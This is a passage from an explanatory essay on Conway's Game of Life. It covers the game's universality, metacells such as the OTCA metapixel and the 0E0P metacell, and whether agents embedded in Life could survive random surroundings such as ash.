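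Myreen and Carneiro did this for their gates with HOL4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They put a variable in place of each incoming spaceship, so that a single simulation covers what happens whether or not it arrives. They ran the gate for 60 generations and compared the result with the starting state. If the two match, except that every variable has moved one place along, the gate will behave correctly forever. As far as they know, nobody had verified a construction in a cellular automaton like this before.

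Their work does not yet include a proof of that kind for Life's Turing universality. The result rests on explicit machines that people can run and inspect, together with ordinary reasoning about the machines' parts. This support is much stronger than what existed in 1982, and there is no serious doubt about the result.

### Predicting a pattern's fate

Because Life is Turing universal, no algorithm can predict the fate of every finite pattern. The argument uses an idea from *Winning Ways*, where Conway proposed a computer that destroys itself when it finishes and leaves an empty grid. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any pattern eventually dies out. Applying it to a self-destructing computer loaded with any program would show whether that program halts. This would solve the halting problem, so the algorithm cannot exist.

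The same argument applies to the question of whether a particular dead cell will ever come alive. The builder only has to design the computer to send a glider to that cell when it halts, and at no other time.

Gardner describes Conway's example of a pattern that could search for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem, trying one combination of whole numbers after another, and fade away if it found one. Nobody knew whether it would run forever until 1994, when Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed a proof that there are no counterexamples, so the search would never end. Proofs like this about individual patterns are possible because undecidability excludes only a single method that works for all patterns.

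The fate of many patterns is easy to find. Gardner reports that Life players know what happens to all 102 distinct arrangements of cells that fit inside a three-by-three square. Questions about a fixed number of generations are also decidable. For example, running a pattern for 1,000 generations settles whether it will be dead by then. If a pattern does die out, a long enough run will show it, but no run, however long, can by itself show that a pattern will never die.

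Even small patterns can be erratic. A row of ten live cells becomes an oscillator with a period of 15, a row of eleven leaves two blinkers, and rows of 14 and 15 vanish. This irregularity doesn't make the fate of rows undecidable. The undecidability proof relies on enormous patterns designed as computers, and it doesn't show how hard it is to predict rows or ash.

### Reading the result from outside

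In every version of the theorem, the encoder and decoder are outside the grid. A person, or a program on an ordinary computer, applies the encoder before generation 0 and the decoder after the machine halts.

Durand and Róka's AND gate releases a glider only when two gliders arrive. The function it computes depends on how we encode bits as gliders, and nothing in the cells favours one encoding over another. If a glider means 1 and an empty slot means 0, the gate computes AND. If a glider means 0 and an empty slot means 1, the same collisions compute OR, because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

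People who use Life as a computer can choose how to interpret the cells and stick to that choice. The problem is more serious for an embedded agent, because nobody outside the grid translates its surroundings into the format its circuits accept. Turing universality guarantees that a suitable starting grid exists for each program and input, but not that whatever lies next to a pattern is an input to it. In *The "Life" cellular automaton*, McCarthy imagines a computer in Life that has a complete description of its world's starting state because someone has stored a list of all the live cells outside it in its data.

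## How can Life simulate itself, and where would an agent inside the simulation live?

McCarthy's computer stores its world as a list of live cells. Life can also simulate a world directly, using one large pattern for each cell. It can do this because it is intrinsically universal, meaning that it can simulate every other two-dimensional cellular automaton block by block. Any world that a two-dimensional cellular automaton can produce, including one much more hospitable to agents than Life, can therefore run inside Life.

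### One rule inside another

Durand and Róka define simulation with a single equation. A cellular automaton B simulates a cellular automaton A if there is an encoding f and a whole number T such that, for every grid c of A,

f(A(c)) = B^T(f(c))

The symbols mean the following:

- c is a complete grid of A, with a state for every cell.
- A(c) is the same grid one step later.
- f(c) is the grid of B that represents c. No two grids of A have the same representation.
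- B^T means T steps of B. T can depend on the encoding but not on c.

Each side of the equation turns c into a grid of B. The left side runs A for one step and then encodes the result with f. The right side encodes c with f and then runs B for T steps. If the two sides are equal for every c, then n steps of A correspond to nT steps of B, for any n. B is intrinsically universal if it can simulate every A of the same dimension in this way.

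The encoding must also be local and uniform. Each block of B depends only on a few nearby cells of c, and the same encoding rule applies everywhere, so shifting c by one cell shifts f(c) by one block. This rules out the trick that made the shift automaton look universal, because the encoder only looks up each cell in a short list of blocks.

Ollinger (2009), in *Intrinsically Universal Cellular Automata*, notes that intrinsic universality implies Turing universality but that the reverse is false. A Turing machine changes one square of tape at a time, while a simulated automaton has to update every cell of an infinite grid within the same T steps. Rule 110 is Turing universal, but Ollinger lists its intrinsic universality as an open problem. The collisions used in the existing proof of Turing universality are not enough to settle it. Cotler and colleagues similarly distinguish local from global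 simulation.

### One circuit per block

Durand and Róka's proof that Life is intrinsically universal starts by writing the states of A, the cellular automaton to be simulated, in binary. Suppose A has four states, so each takes two bits. If a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of four neighbours, A's rule is a function from ten bits to two. Gliders and guns can compute any such function, so some Life circuit computes A's rule.

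The next step is to divide the Life grid into large square blocks, one for each cell of A, and put a copy of the circuit in every block. Wires, which are paths for gliders, carry each circuit's output to the inputs of the circuits that use it.

The remaining problem is timing, because the wires have different lengths and all the inputs to a circuit have to arrive together. A builder can delay a signal by folding its wire back and forth, but the block may not have enough room. Durand and Róka solve this by enlarging the whole layout. If everything becomes ten times longer, the differences in wire length also grow tenfold, but the area available for folded wire grows a hundredfold, so at some size every delay fits. Wires that cross need extra delays to keep their signals from colliding, which may mean enlarging the layout again. T is the time the finished layout takes to complete one round.

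This proves that suitable blocks exist but doesn't give their size. As in Myreen and Carneiro's theorem, even a blank cell needs a circuit to compute from its neighbours' states whether it will become live.

### Inside the OTCA metapixel

A block of this kind is called a metacell or unit cell. The best known is the OTCA metapixel, which Brice Due built in 2005 and 2006 and which the Tetris computer uses. According to LifeWiki's *OTCA metapixel*, each one is a square 2,048 cells wide that overlaps its neighbours by five cells on each side. Here, a tick means one step of the simulated grid, which takes 35,328 generations.

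Amanda Ghassaei worked out how it operates, mostly by watching it run. The clock is a stream of spaceships that hits a block every 184 generations. Each hit pulls the block eight cells closer to the source of the stream and releases a glider to one side. A fence of eaters absorbs most of these gliders, but seven of them pass through holes in the fence during each tick. They set off everything else:

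1. **Counting.** Three of the gliders launch a train of nine lightweight spaceships, which travels clockwise past all eight neighbours. If a neighbour is on, a pond (a small still object) lies in the train's path. The leading spaceship hits the pond and both disappear. With four neighbours on, five spaceships come back.
2. **Looking up the rule.** Another spaceship meets the train head-on. The place where they collide depends on how many spaceships are missing from the front. The collision sends two gliders in opposite directions, towards two columns that each have nine slots, numbered 0 to 8. One column stores the rule for birth and the other the rule for survival. For Life, there is an eater in slot 3 of the birth column and in slots 2 and 3 of the survival column. An eater absorbs the glider. If the slot is empty, the glider goes on to make a pond, which then blocks the spaceship that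 reads that column.
3. **Deciding.** The metapixel switches state if it is on and the survival condition fails, or if it is off and the birth condition holds. Otherwise it stays as it is.
4. **Informing the neighbours.** A boat in a particular place means that the metapixel is off. A middleweight spaceship flies towards that place, and if the boat is there, the spaceship crashes into it without destroying it. If there is no boat, the spaceship continues counterclockwise around the metapixel and sets up a pond for each of the eight neighbours to count.

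Four cases show how the count leads to the result under the rule of Life:

| State | Neighbours on | Spaceships that return | Birth condition | Survival condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 2 | 7 | Fails | Holds | Stays off |
| Off | 3 | 6 | Holds | Holds | Switches on |
| On | 2 | 7 | Fails | Holds | Stays on |
| On | 4 | 5 | Fails | Fails | Switches off |

The memory for each neighbour's state starts as a beehive, which stands for 0, according to Life Lexicon's *Honey bit*. A glider turns the beehive into a block and a pond, which together stand for 1. When a spaceship from the train hits the pond, the collision leaves a beehive again, so the memory can be reused in the next tick.

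A metapixel that is on also fills its interior with two streams of spaceships, which meet in the middle and destroy one another, so the square looks bright when a viewer zooms out. The display is only for people, since neighbouring metapixels rely on the ponds.

A builder can change the metapixel's rule by moving the eaters. There are 18 slots, so the metapixel can follow any of 2¹⁸ (262,144) rules. In all of them, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and the number of live neighbours.

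### Bell's unit cell and the p1 megacell

David Bell built the first explicit unit Life cell, according to LifeWiki's *David Bell*. His 1996 design is 500 cells across and takes 5,760 generations per tick, which makes it about six times faster than Due's. LifeWiki's *Unit cell* notes that the design's on and off states differ by a single glider, so a simulated pattern is almost impossible to see from a distance. In 2004 Jared Prince modified the design to carry two or more layers of simulated Life on the same blocks.

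Even the empty space inside a metacell is part of the design, because its width affects when gliders arrive. *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* (2005) describes an attempt to stretch Bell's cell from 500 to 512 cells across. A glider takes 48 generations to cover the extra 12 cells, but the circuits run on gliders 30 generations apart, so most of the circuits had to be retimed. Stretching by 15 cells would have been much easier, because a glider covers that distance in exactly two periods of 30.

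Goucher's p1 megacell of 2008 is much larger, at 32,768 cells across, and takes 16,777,216 generations per tick, but it can follow any rule with two states and eight neighbours, including rules that depend on which neighbours are live, not just how many. According to LifeWiki's *p1 megacell*, the pattern stores the rule in a row of 512 positions, each with an intact eater for "on" or a damaged one for "off".

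To find the right eater, the megacell's neighbours are numbered 0 to 7 and the megacell itself is numbered 8. Each cell N that is on adds 2ᴺ gliders, and each glider moves a marker block along to the next eater. If only neighbours 0, 1 and 2 are on, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 gliders move the marker to eater 7, counting from zero. That eater must be intact, because in Life three live neighbours cause a birth. If the megacell were on as well, it would add 256 gliders and the marker would stop at eater 263. Each of the 512 arrangements of the nine cells has its own eater, which can be intact or not, so 2⁵¹² different rules are possible.

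### A metacell that builds its neighbours

All these metacells need a circuit for every simulated cell, including the dead ones. A glider made of metapixels can only move across metapixels that are already there, so a simulated pattern cannot grow beyond the area the builder has tiled.

Goucher removed this limitation with the 0E0P metacell, which he completed in 2018. He had explained the name in the forum thread *Sample metapatterns made of Calcyman's metacells*, saying that the metacell's "off" pattern would be literally empty. When a 0E0P metacell switches off, it removes itself from the grid, and when a simulated cell comes to life, a neighbouring metacell has to build the new one.

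It simulates rules with eight states, numbered 0 to 7, in which each cell has four neighbours. Goucher describes the cycle on his blog, in cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication*. Each metacell receives a signal between 1 and 7 from every neighbour that exists, and the absence of a neighbour counts as 0. If the four signals are a, b, c and d, the metacell calculates

8³a + 8²b + 8c + d

and looks up that position in a table with 4,096 entries. For signals 3, 0, 0 and 5, the position is 3 × 512 + 0 + 0 + 5 = 1,541. Four zeros give position 0 and four sevens give 4,095, so every combination has its own entry. The entry is the metacell's new state.

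If the new state is 0, the metacell destroys itself at once. Otherwise it builds a copy of itself in each vacant neighbouring place, sends its new state to all four neighbours, and then destroys itself. A simulated cell that stays alive is therefore a series of new machines, built one after another on the same spot.

Goucher's video shows this happening to a single metacell. It builds four copies, one on each side, and disappears. The four copies then build nine more, one in the original place and eight further out, bringing the total to 13. The four destroy themselves, then the outer eight do, and only the middle one remains. The table can produce a different outcome for the middle metacell because it has four neighbours to send it signals, while each of the outer ones has only one or two.

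A metacell stores the instructions for copying itself as a long sequence of gliders in an inner region called the nucleus. These gliders travel along a single path and hit a target, and the gaps between them determine whether the target moves or sends out a new glider. The new gliders build the copy one collision at a time, with each collision settling before the next glider arrives. cp4space calls this method single-channel, slow-salvo construction. Some parts of the metacell repeat so often that their instructions form subroutines, and Goucher recalls the machine using each one 1,024 times.

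According to *Shrinking The 0E0P Metacell*, a forum discussion started by Anivec (2024), Goucher worked on the metacell's design from 2014 to 2018. A full cycle has 22 stages and lasts about 2³⁶ (69 billion) generations. Towards the end, a master clock sends out a series of signals that remove the circuits piece by piece, because some are accessible only after others are gone. Johnston and Greene had to reverse-engineer this clock for their textbook *Conway's Game of Life*.

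Others are trying to make a smaller version. In *0E0P constructions*, Hippo.69 (2026) reported in August 2026 that a demonstration of the outer shell was working, and hoped to finish the whole metacell in 2026 or 2027.

### Why a blank "off" state matters

With the 0E0P metacell, any finite pattern in the simulated automaton is also a finite pattern in Life, so Life can reproduce behaviour from other rules. For example, HighLife, a relative of Life, has a small pattern that copies itself. Building that pattern from 0E0P metacells gives a pattern that copies itself in Life, whereas a version built from OTCA metapixels would stop at the edge of the tiling.

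A blank "off" state also allows one construction to prove both that Life is intrinsically universal and that it can run any program on a blank grid. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, credit Goucher with such a construction, which simulates every automaton and represents its blank cells as blocks of dead Life cells.

The only remaining restriction is that four signals of 0 must lead to state 0, because otherwise machines would have to form by themselves in empty space. Each of the other 4,095 entries can be any of the eight states, so the metacell can follow 8⁴⁰⁹⁵ = 2¹²²⁸⁵ rules. These include versions of every two-state rule with eight neighbours that leaves blank space blank, though these versions run at half speed.

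| Metacell | Cells across | Generations per tick | Possible rules | "Off" state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's unit Life cell, 1996 | 500 | 5,760 | 1 | Full of circuits |
| OTCA metapixel, 2006 | 2,048 | 35,328 | 2¹⁸ | Full of circuits |
| p1 megacell, 2008 | 32,768 | 16,777,216 | 2⁵¹² | Full of circuits |
| 0E0P metacell, 2018 | 262,144 | About 69 billion | 2¹²²⁸⁵ | Blank |

The width of the 0E0P metacell in the table follows from Goucher's plan to make it the square root of the period.

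### Life inside Life inside Life

A metapixel that follows the rule of Life can be part of a larger metapixel. This meta-metapixel is 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 cells across, and one of its ticks takes 35,328 × 35,328 generations, or about 1.25 billion. In December 2016 Goucher presented a blinker built at this scale. A blinker repeats every two ticks, so this one repeats every 2,496,135,168 generations. According to LifeWiki, Golly, a program for running cellular automata, can run the full period in about a day. A third level would be 8.6 billion cells across and take 44 trillion generations per tick.

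Everything in a simulated world moves slowly compared with patterns on the grid below it. A simulated glider moves one metapixel diagonally every four ticks, which is 2,048 cells in 141,312 generations, or 1/69 of a cell per generation. A real glider moves at 1/4 of a cell per generation, about 17 times as fast. With two levels of simulation, a glider slows to about 1/1,190 of a cell per generation.

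Nothing in the simulated world can travel faster than one metapixel per tick, the simulated speed of light. A real glider with a clear path could cross the width of a metapixel in 8,192 generations, which is less than a quarter of a tick, so it could travel at more than four times that speed.

### Where the simulated agent lives

An agent made of single cells could be rebuilt out of metapixels, as could any machine that people have already built in Life. Built this way, Rendell's first Turing machine would be about 3.5 million cells long and 3.3 million wide, and it would need 5.85 billion generations to double a row of two ones. Measured in ticks of the simulated grid, the calculation would take exactly as long as before.

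This agent has two sets of surroundings. Its simulated surroundings are the states of the metapixels beyond its edge, which its sensors respond to and its actions change. Its underlying surroundings are the real Life cells, including the gaps between circuits inside each metapixel and whatever lies beyond the last metapixel. The agent has no sensors for these cells, although its existence depends on them.

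The equation f(A(c)) = B^T(f(c)) holds for every c, so the simulated surroundings can be arbitrarily disorderly. A simulated agent might run into simulated ash and fall apart, just as a real pattern might among real ash. But the simulated ash consists of metapixels in perfect working order, and a simulated collision never damages their clocks or knocks an eater out of a rule column.

The equation applies only to Life grids that f can produce, and these are extremely rare. A square 2,048 cells across can be filled in 2^4,194,304 ways, but at the start of a tick, an encoding for a given rule uses only two of them, one for "on" and one for "off".

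A small change to the underlying cells can take the pattern out of that set. If a stray pond sits where a metapixel checks one of its neighbours, the passing train loses an extra spaceship and the metapixel counts one live neighbour too many. A metapixel that was off with two live neighbours then switches on. The simulated agent would find a live cell where the laws of its world allow none. It could not have predicted this, because the stray pond was never part of any metapixel's simulated state. Worse damage could stop the metapixel altogether, though how much damage machines in Life can withstand is a separate question.

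Some other cellular automaton may have a rule under which structures repair themselves and agents do well among debris. Because Life is intrinsically universal, it can simulate that automaton, and it would then contain agents that do well among simulated debris. Against real ash, those agents would be only as robust as the metacells underneath them, which follow the ordinary rule of Life and need orderly surroundings. Adding more levels of simulation doesn't help, because every level depends on the lowest one.

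The 0E0P metacell needs less preparation than the others because a blank grid is enough, but the grid must be blank. A metacell treats a neighbouring place as vacant if it receives no signal from there. Ash sends no signals, so the metacell would start building on top of it, using gliders whose paths are correct only in empty space. Random regions settle to a density of about one live cell in 35, at which a single "vacant" place would contain some two billion live cells.

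## What follows for agents from the fact that Life can run any program?

The 0E0P metacell needs empty ground to build on, and so do the computers that people have built in Life. There is a short argument for agents in Life that never mentions the ground:

1. The agent's policy is computable.
2. For every computable function, some pattern in Life computes it.
3. Therefore, some pattern in Life computes the agent's policy.

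A policy is the complete rule for what an agent does. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines it as a function from histories to actions, where a history lists everything the agent has done and observed so far, including its rewards. Chapman's and Rendell's machines support the second premise. The argument is valid, and its conclusion is true of any agent that satisfies the first premise, but a pattern can compute an agent's policy without being an agent.

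### A perfect player of noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses is small enough that we can work through the whole argument. If we number the squares 1 to 9 from the top left, and write 0 for an empty square, 1 for a cross and 2 for a nought, every board becomes a row of nine digits. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 such rows, many of which never occur in a real game. A program can find the best move on each board by playing out every continuation and working backwards from the results. A player who always makes these moves never loses.

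Suppose the machine plays crosses and its tape says 122010000, which is this board:

```
X O O
. X .
. . .
```

The machine changes the last digit to 1, which completes the diagonal, and halts. The board fits in nine of Rendell's stack cells. This player doesn't need a Turing machine, since a finite circuit could hold a table with the right move for every board.

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) makes the same argument with chess. A universal Turing machine can mimic any chess program, so Dennett imagined a Life pattern that plays chess against itself. To most observers it would look like an enormous, meaningless array of dots. Someone who knew how the pattern encoded moves could predict the next stream of gliders by working out a good chess move, which takes far less effort than updating all the cells.

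Because Life can run any program, choosing good moves takes nothing beyond cells that respond to their neighbours, and a pattern in Life can compute any computable policy. McCarthy, in *The "Life" cellular automaton*, imagined several computers in one grid, each programmed with goals that require it to cooperate and compete with the others. He thought they would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another, even though each knew the rule of Life and the entire starting grid. If a program can ascribe beliefs and purposes in this way, a pattern in Life can run that program.

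### Agents that no program can run

The first premise excludes AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, because AIXI is not computable. Some uncomputable functions are limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it reaches the right one, though nobody can tell which revision is the last. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even limit computable.

They trace the failure to two causes. Two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, which is hard to establish, and the usual definition of expected reward over an infinite future assumes that the agent survives forever. The agent becomes limit computable if it only has to come within some small margin of the best possible reward and a different definition removes the assumption about survival. A pattern in Life could then produce better and better guesses at what this agent would do next, but could never certify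 that a guess was final.

For any fixed lifetime, however, some pattern in Life could store AIXI's policy. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, receives one of two possible percepts after each, and acts three times. Its policy must specify an action at the start, after each of the two possible first percepts, and after each of the four possible pairs of percepts. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations and 2⁷ = 128 policies. At least one of the 128 is AIXI's, and a pattern in Life could store any of them as a short table. Yet Leike and Hutter's results imply that, for some ways of setting up AIXI, no single program can compute the right table for every lifetime.

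An infinite starting grid could contain AIXI's entire policy as an infinite table, and a machine could look up each action there. But this puts the answers in the starting configuration, which is the same trick that made the shift automaton look universal.

AIXI's absence matters little for the study of embedded agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI considers only environments less powerful than itself, so it has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) favour a variant called reflective AIXI, which adds an oracle, a black box that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult the oracle. The agent is then as powerful as its environments, and a randomised program can approximate it. However, reflective AIXI still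 assumes unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation.

The model closest to an agent made of cells comes from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treat the agent as bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little about the agent.

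### Getting the board onto the tape

Suppose the noughts-and-crosses board is out in the grid, 5,000 cells from the machine. Each of its nine squares holds a block for a nought, a beehive for a cross, or nothing if it is empty. The perfect player can't read or change this board, because a Turing machine, as Rendell notes, has no contact with the outside world except through its tape, which holds the input before it starts and the output when it stops.

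Universality guarantees that some pattern can turn 122010000 into 122010001, but not that one can detect a block 5,000 cells away and write a 2, or read the final 1 and build a beehive on the ninth plot. Adding an encoder to the program doesn't help, because the larger program also needs its input on a tape.

Dennett's chess machine and McCarthy's computers avoid the problem because they don't have to find anything out. The chess machine plays against itself, so the whole game takes place on its tape, and someone has stored the starting grid in the computers' memory.

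A policy also doesn't specify how long the agent takes to choose an action. In Leike and Hutter's framework, the agent and its environment take turns, as in noughts and crosses, and the environment doesn't change while the agent decides. A Life grid keeps changing. During one step of Rendell's first Turing machine, a glider travels 2,760 cells, which is more than the machine's width. If the machine needs 100 steps to choose a move, a glider that starts 276,000 cells away can reach it by the time it finishes.

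A glider that hits the stack could change one of the digits, and the machine would then play perfectly for a position that differs from the one in the actual game. The glider could also wreck the machine. Dennett noted that debris might drift in and "break" the chess player before the game was over.

### Two claims with different quantifiers

The universality theorem and the claim that Life has room for embedded agents are easy to confuse in ordinary English. Written out, they look quite different:

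- **Universality:** for every program, there is a pattern that runs it in blank surroundings.
- **Embedded agency:** there is a pattern that, in most surroundings, keeps running, stays informed about those surroundings and has effects on them.

In symbols, with p for a program, P for a pattern and s for the surroundings:

∀p ∃P: Runs(P, p, blank)

∃P, for most s: Persists(P, s) ∧ Informed(P, s) ∧ Affects(P, s)

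The theorem shows that Life can run any program in fixed surroundings. An embedded agent may need to run only one program, but it has to do so in surroundings that vary.

"Most" has to refer to a particular range of surroundings. People die quickly in space, so they would fail the test if it meant most of the universe. The fair range is whatever the agent is likely to meet. In Life this could mean random cells or settled ash, and the agent could be required to succeed in, say, 99% of cases.

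The order of the quantifiers also matters. In the second claim the pattern comes first, so a single pattern has to cope with whatever surroundings it gets. The reversed claim, that for most surroundings there is some pattern that does well in them, is much easier to satisfy, because a builder could inspect the surroundings and design a pattern to suit them. McCarthy's computers meet only this weaker standard, because a different starting grid would require a different list in their memory and therefore a different pattern.

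### An automaton where every program runs and nothing lasts

The first claim does not imply the second. One counterexample is enough to prove this, and the following automaton exists only for that purpose. It is Life with a third state, which we can call rust:

- A cell that is rust, or has rust among its eight neighbours, is rust in the next generation.
- Every other cell follows the ordinary rule of Life.

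*Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise* (2017) calls a state like this "spreading" and notes that an automaton can have at most one, because a cell that touched two different spreading states would have to take both states at once. Neither of Life's states is spreading.

Rust never appears unless some is already there. A grid that starts without rust therefore behaves exactly as it would in Life, so every machine that works on a blank grid in Life also works in the new automaton. The new automaton is therefore Turing universal, with the same patterns, encoding and running times. It is also intrinsically universal, because the blocks Durand and Róka use to simulate other automata contain no rust.

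Now put a pattern that fits in a square n cells across into random surroundings, where each outside cell has some probability q of being rust. The border of width d around the square contains

N = (n + 2d)² − n²

cells, so the chance that none of them is rust is (1 − q)^N. As the border gets wider, N grows without limit and this chance shrinks towards zero, however small q is. So there is certain to be rust at some distance. If the nearest is d cells from the square, it covers the entire square by generation d + n − 1. Gliders that the pattern sends out can't escape either, because rust spreads at the speed of light and they travel at a quarter of it.

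For example, suppose one outside cell in a million starts as rust. A border ten cells wide around Rendell's machine with the growing tape contains over 3.2 million cells, so there is a 96% chance that at least one of them starts as rust. If one does, the rust covers the machine's whole starting area within 81,166 generations, which is less than a thousandth of the time the machine needs to double a row of three ones.

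So in this automaton, every program has a pattern that runs it in blank surroundings, but no pattern lasts in random ones. Universality alone therefore can't show that some patterns in Life do last in random surroundings.

### Is the example too contrived?

A weaker form of rust leads to the same result. Suppose a cell turns to rust only if at least two of its four nearest neighbours (above, below, left and right) are rust, and Life's rule counts rust as dead. The spread of rust then depends only on where it started, not on what the live and dead cells do. *Cold Dynamics in Cellular Automata* (Theyssier, 2022) describes a two-state automaton in which one state spreads this way. If the starting cells are random, that state takes over the whole grid with probability 1, however rare it was at the start.

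The outcome changes if a cell needs three rusty neighbours to rust. Theyssier notes that a two-by-two square without rust then stays that way forever. Each cell in the square has two clean neighbours inside it, so at most two of its four neighbours can be rust. The same is true of any larger rectangle, so rust could never enter Rendell's machine, although stray live cells still could.

On a rust-free grid, Life behaves the same under each of these versions of rust, so it can run the same programs. Whether a pattern is safe from rust depends on a number that isn't used in the proof of universality.

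Some automata not designed as counterexamples also combine computation with conditions that seem difficult for agents. In Life Without Death, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, as in Life, but live cells never die. Griffeath and Moore (1996) proved in *Life Without Death is P-complete* that this rule can express any Boolean circuit. The wires are "ladders", tracks of live cells that grow in a straight line, and one ladder can stop another by blocking its path. Because the ladders are permanent, each gate works only once. Starting patterns also tend to produce spreading disorder that Griffeath and Moore call chaotic lava, and a single well-placed cell can stop a ladder.

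Life Without Death is a freezing automaton, in which cells can change only in one direction through an ordered set of states, so each cell changes a limited number of times and then stays the same forever. Theyssier explains that even one-dimensional freezing automata can simulate register machines, because each step of the calculation takes place in a fresh cell. An agent in such a world could not keep watch from one spot indefinitely, since its sensors would eventually freeze. It would have to keep moving into fresh cells, which is possible only if some are always within reach.

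Life has no rust, and its cells can change as often as the rule requires, so these automata don't show that Life is a bad place for agents.

### How much is left to engineering?

An optimist could accept all this and still think that universality solves most of the problem of building an agent in Life. On this view, Life supports the computation an agent needs, and a universal machine can run any policy. Builders can therefore treat the agent's "brain" as solved, and the remaining work on sensors, shielding and ways of acting on the grid is engineering.

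Open-ended evolution may require universality, but a single agent can manage with less. In Antikythera's *Survival*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas writes that open-ended evolution requires a universal constructor of the kind John von Neumann described, a machine that builds other machines from coded descriptions. He adds that such a constructor must also be a full Turing machine.

Nothing an agent does in a limited time requires Turing universality, although it may require very large circuits. Any agent that runs for a million generations on an infinite Life grid would do exactly the same things in the same surroundings on a large enough finite grid whose edges wrap around. The grid only has to be wide enough that nothing can travel all the way round in that time. A finite grid has only finitely many possible states, so it is not Turing universal. Unlimited memory matters only for agents that have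 to remember more and more for as long as they exist.

Universality makes writing an agent's program a separate problem from building its body. If someone built a machine in Life that could sense its surroundings, act on them and protect itself, they could give it any computable policy that it could run quickly enough. They wouldn't need to invent a new kind of circuit for each kind of agent.

But calling the other problems engineering assumes that they can be solved. Builders in the rust automaton would have the same universal computers, could run the same policies, and could test sensors and shields on a blank grid for as long as they liked. None of this would help in random surroundings, because the rule allows no shield against rust. Whether Life allows adequate shields depends on what happens when gliders and ash hit a working machine, which the universality proofs did not need to cover.

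## Could a computer in Life survive surroundings that nobody arranged for it?

The parts of a machine in Life react to a stray glider as they would to a signal. Most parts work only if each glider arrives on the right path in the right generation, which a stray glider would do only by luck.

Cells in Life always update correctly, so damage to a machine always starts with live cells elsewhere on the grid. People who study damage often flip a single cell instead, from live to dead or dead to live, which is about the smallest harm the surroundings could do.

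### What one wrong cell does

A block copes well with losing a cell. If one of its four live cells dies, the gap has exactly three live neighbours and fills again in the next generation. An extra live cell is much more dangerous:

```
generation 0     generation 1

# . . .          . # . .
. # # .          # . # .
. # # .          . # # .
```

The extra cell gives the nearest corner of the block a fourth live neighbour, which kills that corner, and gives two dead cells a third live neighbour, which brings them to life. The result is a boat, which never turns back into a block.

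In *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) count 28 positions around a block where flipping one cell permanently changes the block. Flips at four of these positions turn it into a boat, flips at eight turn it into a beehive, and flips at the other 16 erase it. The other common objects have between 25 such positions (the blinker) and 52 (the pond). A glider has 32 on average, and a few of those flips turn it into a block, a beehive, a boat, a loaf or a pond. One flip can therefore remove a glider that carries a signal and leave an obstacle in the path of the next signal.

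Rendell's memory cells, the glider loops that store a Turing machine's rules, show how a small fault becomes a large one. Suppose a stray glider crosses one of these loops, hits a circulating glider, and both vanish:

1. The glider's slot is now empty. The loop recirculates whatever is in it, so the gap comes round again on every lap and nothing puts the glider back.
2. The machine runs normally until it next needs this rule. If the lost glider was in one of the four slots for the next state, the machine then goes to the wrong state.
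3. If that state's number matches none of the rows in the machine's table, no row launches a spaceship and the stacks stop moving. The machine also stops when it has finished a calculation, so an observer could easily mistake the wreck for an answer.

This failure is clean because the collision left nothing behind. A slightly different alignment could leave a block in the loop, and later gliders would crash into it.

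Some circuits fail without losing any parts. Life Lexicon's *Permanent switch* describes a signal path that one glider can turn off by pulling a block out of place. The circuit then absorbs every signal sent through it. In Life Lexicon's *Glider stopper*, a passing glider leaves a beehive that absorbs the next glider from a crossing stream. Designers use these reactions deliberately, but a stray glider on the same path would also trigger them.

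*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021) uses the example of a computer that adds whole numbers. Flint observes that it would stop working if almost any live cell were switched off at any time. He doesn't report a measured failure rate, and some parts, such as the block, can replace a lost cell. But computers like this consist largely of gliders and guns.

Damage can also travel. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas found that some single flips beside common objects produce an R-pentomino, and each of the gliders it emits can hit another part of the machine. Filling the space around a machine with an orderly pattern could make the problem worse. *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (2022) describes a repeating background called köynnös in which no finite change ever settles down, and shows that the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, much as rust does in the invented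 automaton.

### Which surroundings a glider survives

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Randall Beer treated the glider as a very simple organism and examined which disturbances it could undergo and still be a glider. The 24 cells immediately around a glider can be live or dead in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 combinations. Beer tried all of them on both of the glider's basic shapes. One shape did not survive the next generation in 99.57% of cases, and the other did not in 99.87%.

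The first shape survives 72,440 of the settings, but in 43,008 of these it comes out travelling in the opposite direction. A glider that reverses like this can't deliver the signal it was carrying.

A later paper by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), extends the analysis to 78 cells, including the glider itself. About 144 quadrillion arrangements of those cells have a glider at the centre, and only one in 786 of them still has a glider one generation later.

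These percentages give every arrangement equal weight, as if half the surrounding cells were live, but ash is far sparser. If each cell were independently live with a probability of 1 in 35, all 24 neighbours would be dead about half the time. So gliders do cross ash for a while, but they rarely survive hitting anything in it.

### The blank ground that machines build on

A machine that grows runs into whatever lies around it. By the time Rendell's machine with the growing tape has doubled a row of three ones, its stacks are over 17 million cells longer, and a single block in the wrong place would spoil the collisions that build them. The 0E0P metacell needs a large blank square for every copy it builds.

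How likely is it that a patch of ash is blank? Shintyakov (2008), in *Ash*, measured an average density of 0.027982. If each cell is live with that probability, independently of the rest, the chance that a square n cells across is blank is

(1 − 0.027982)^(n²)

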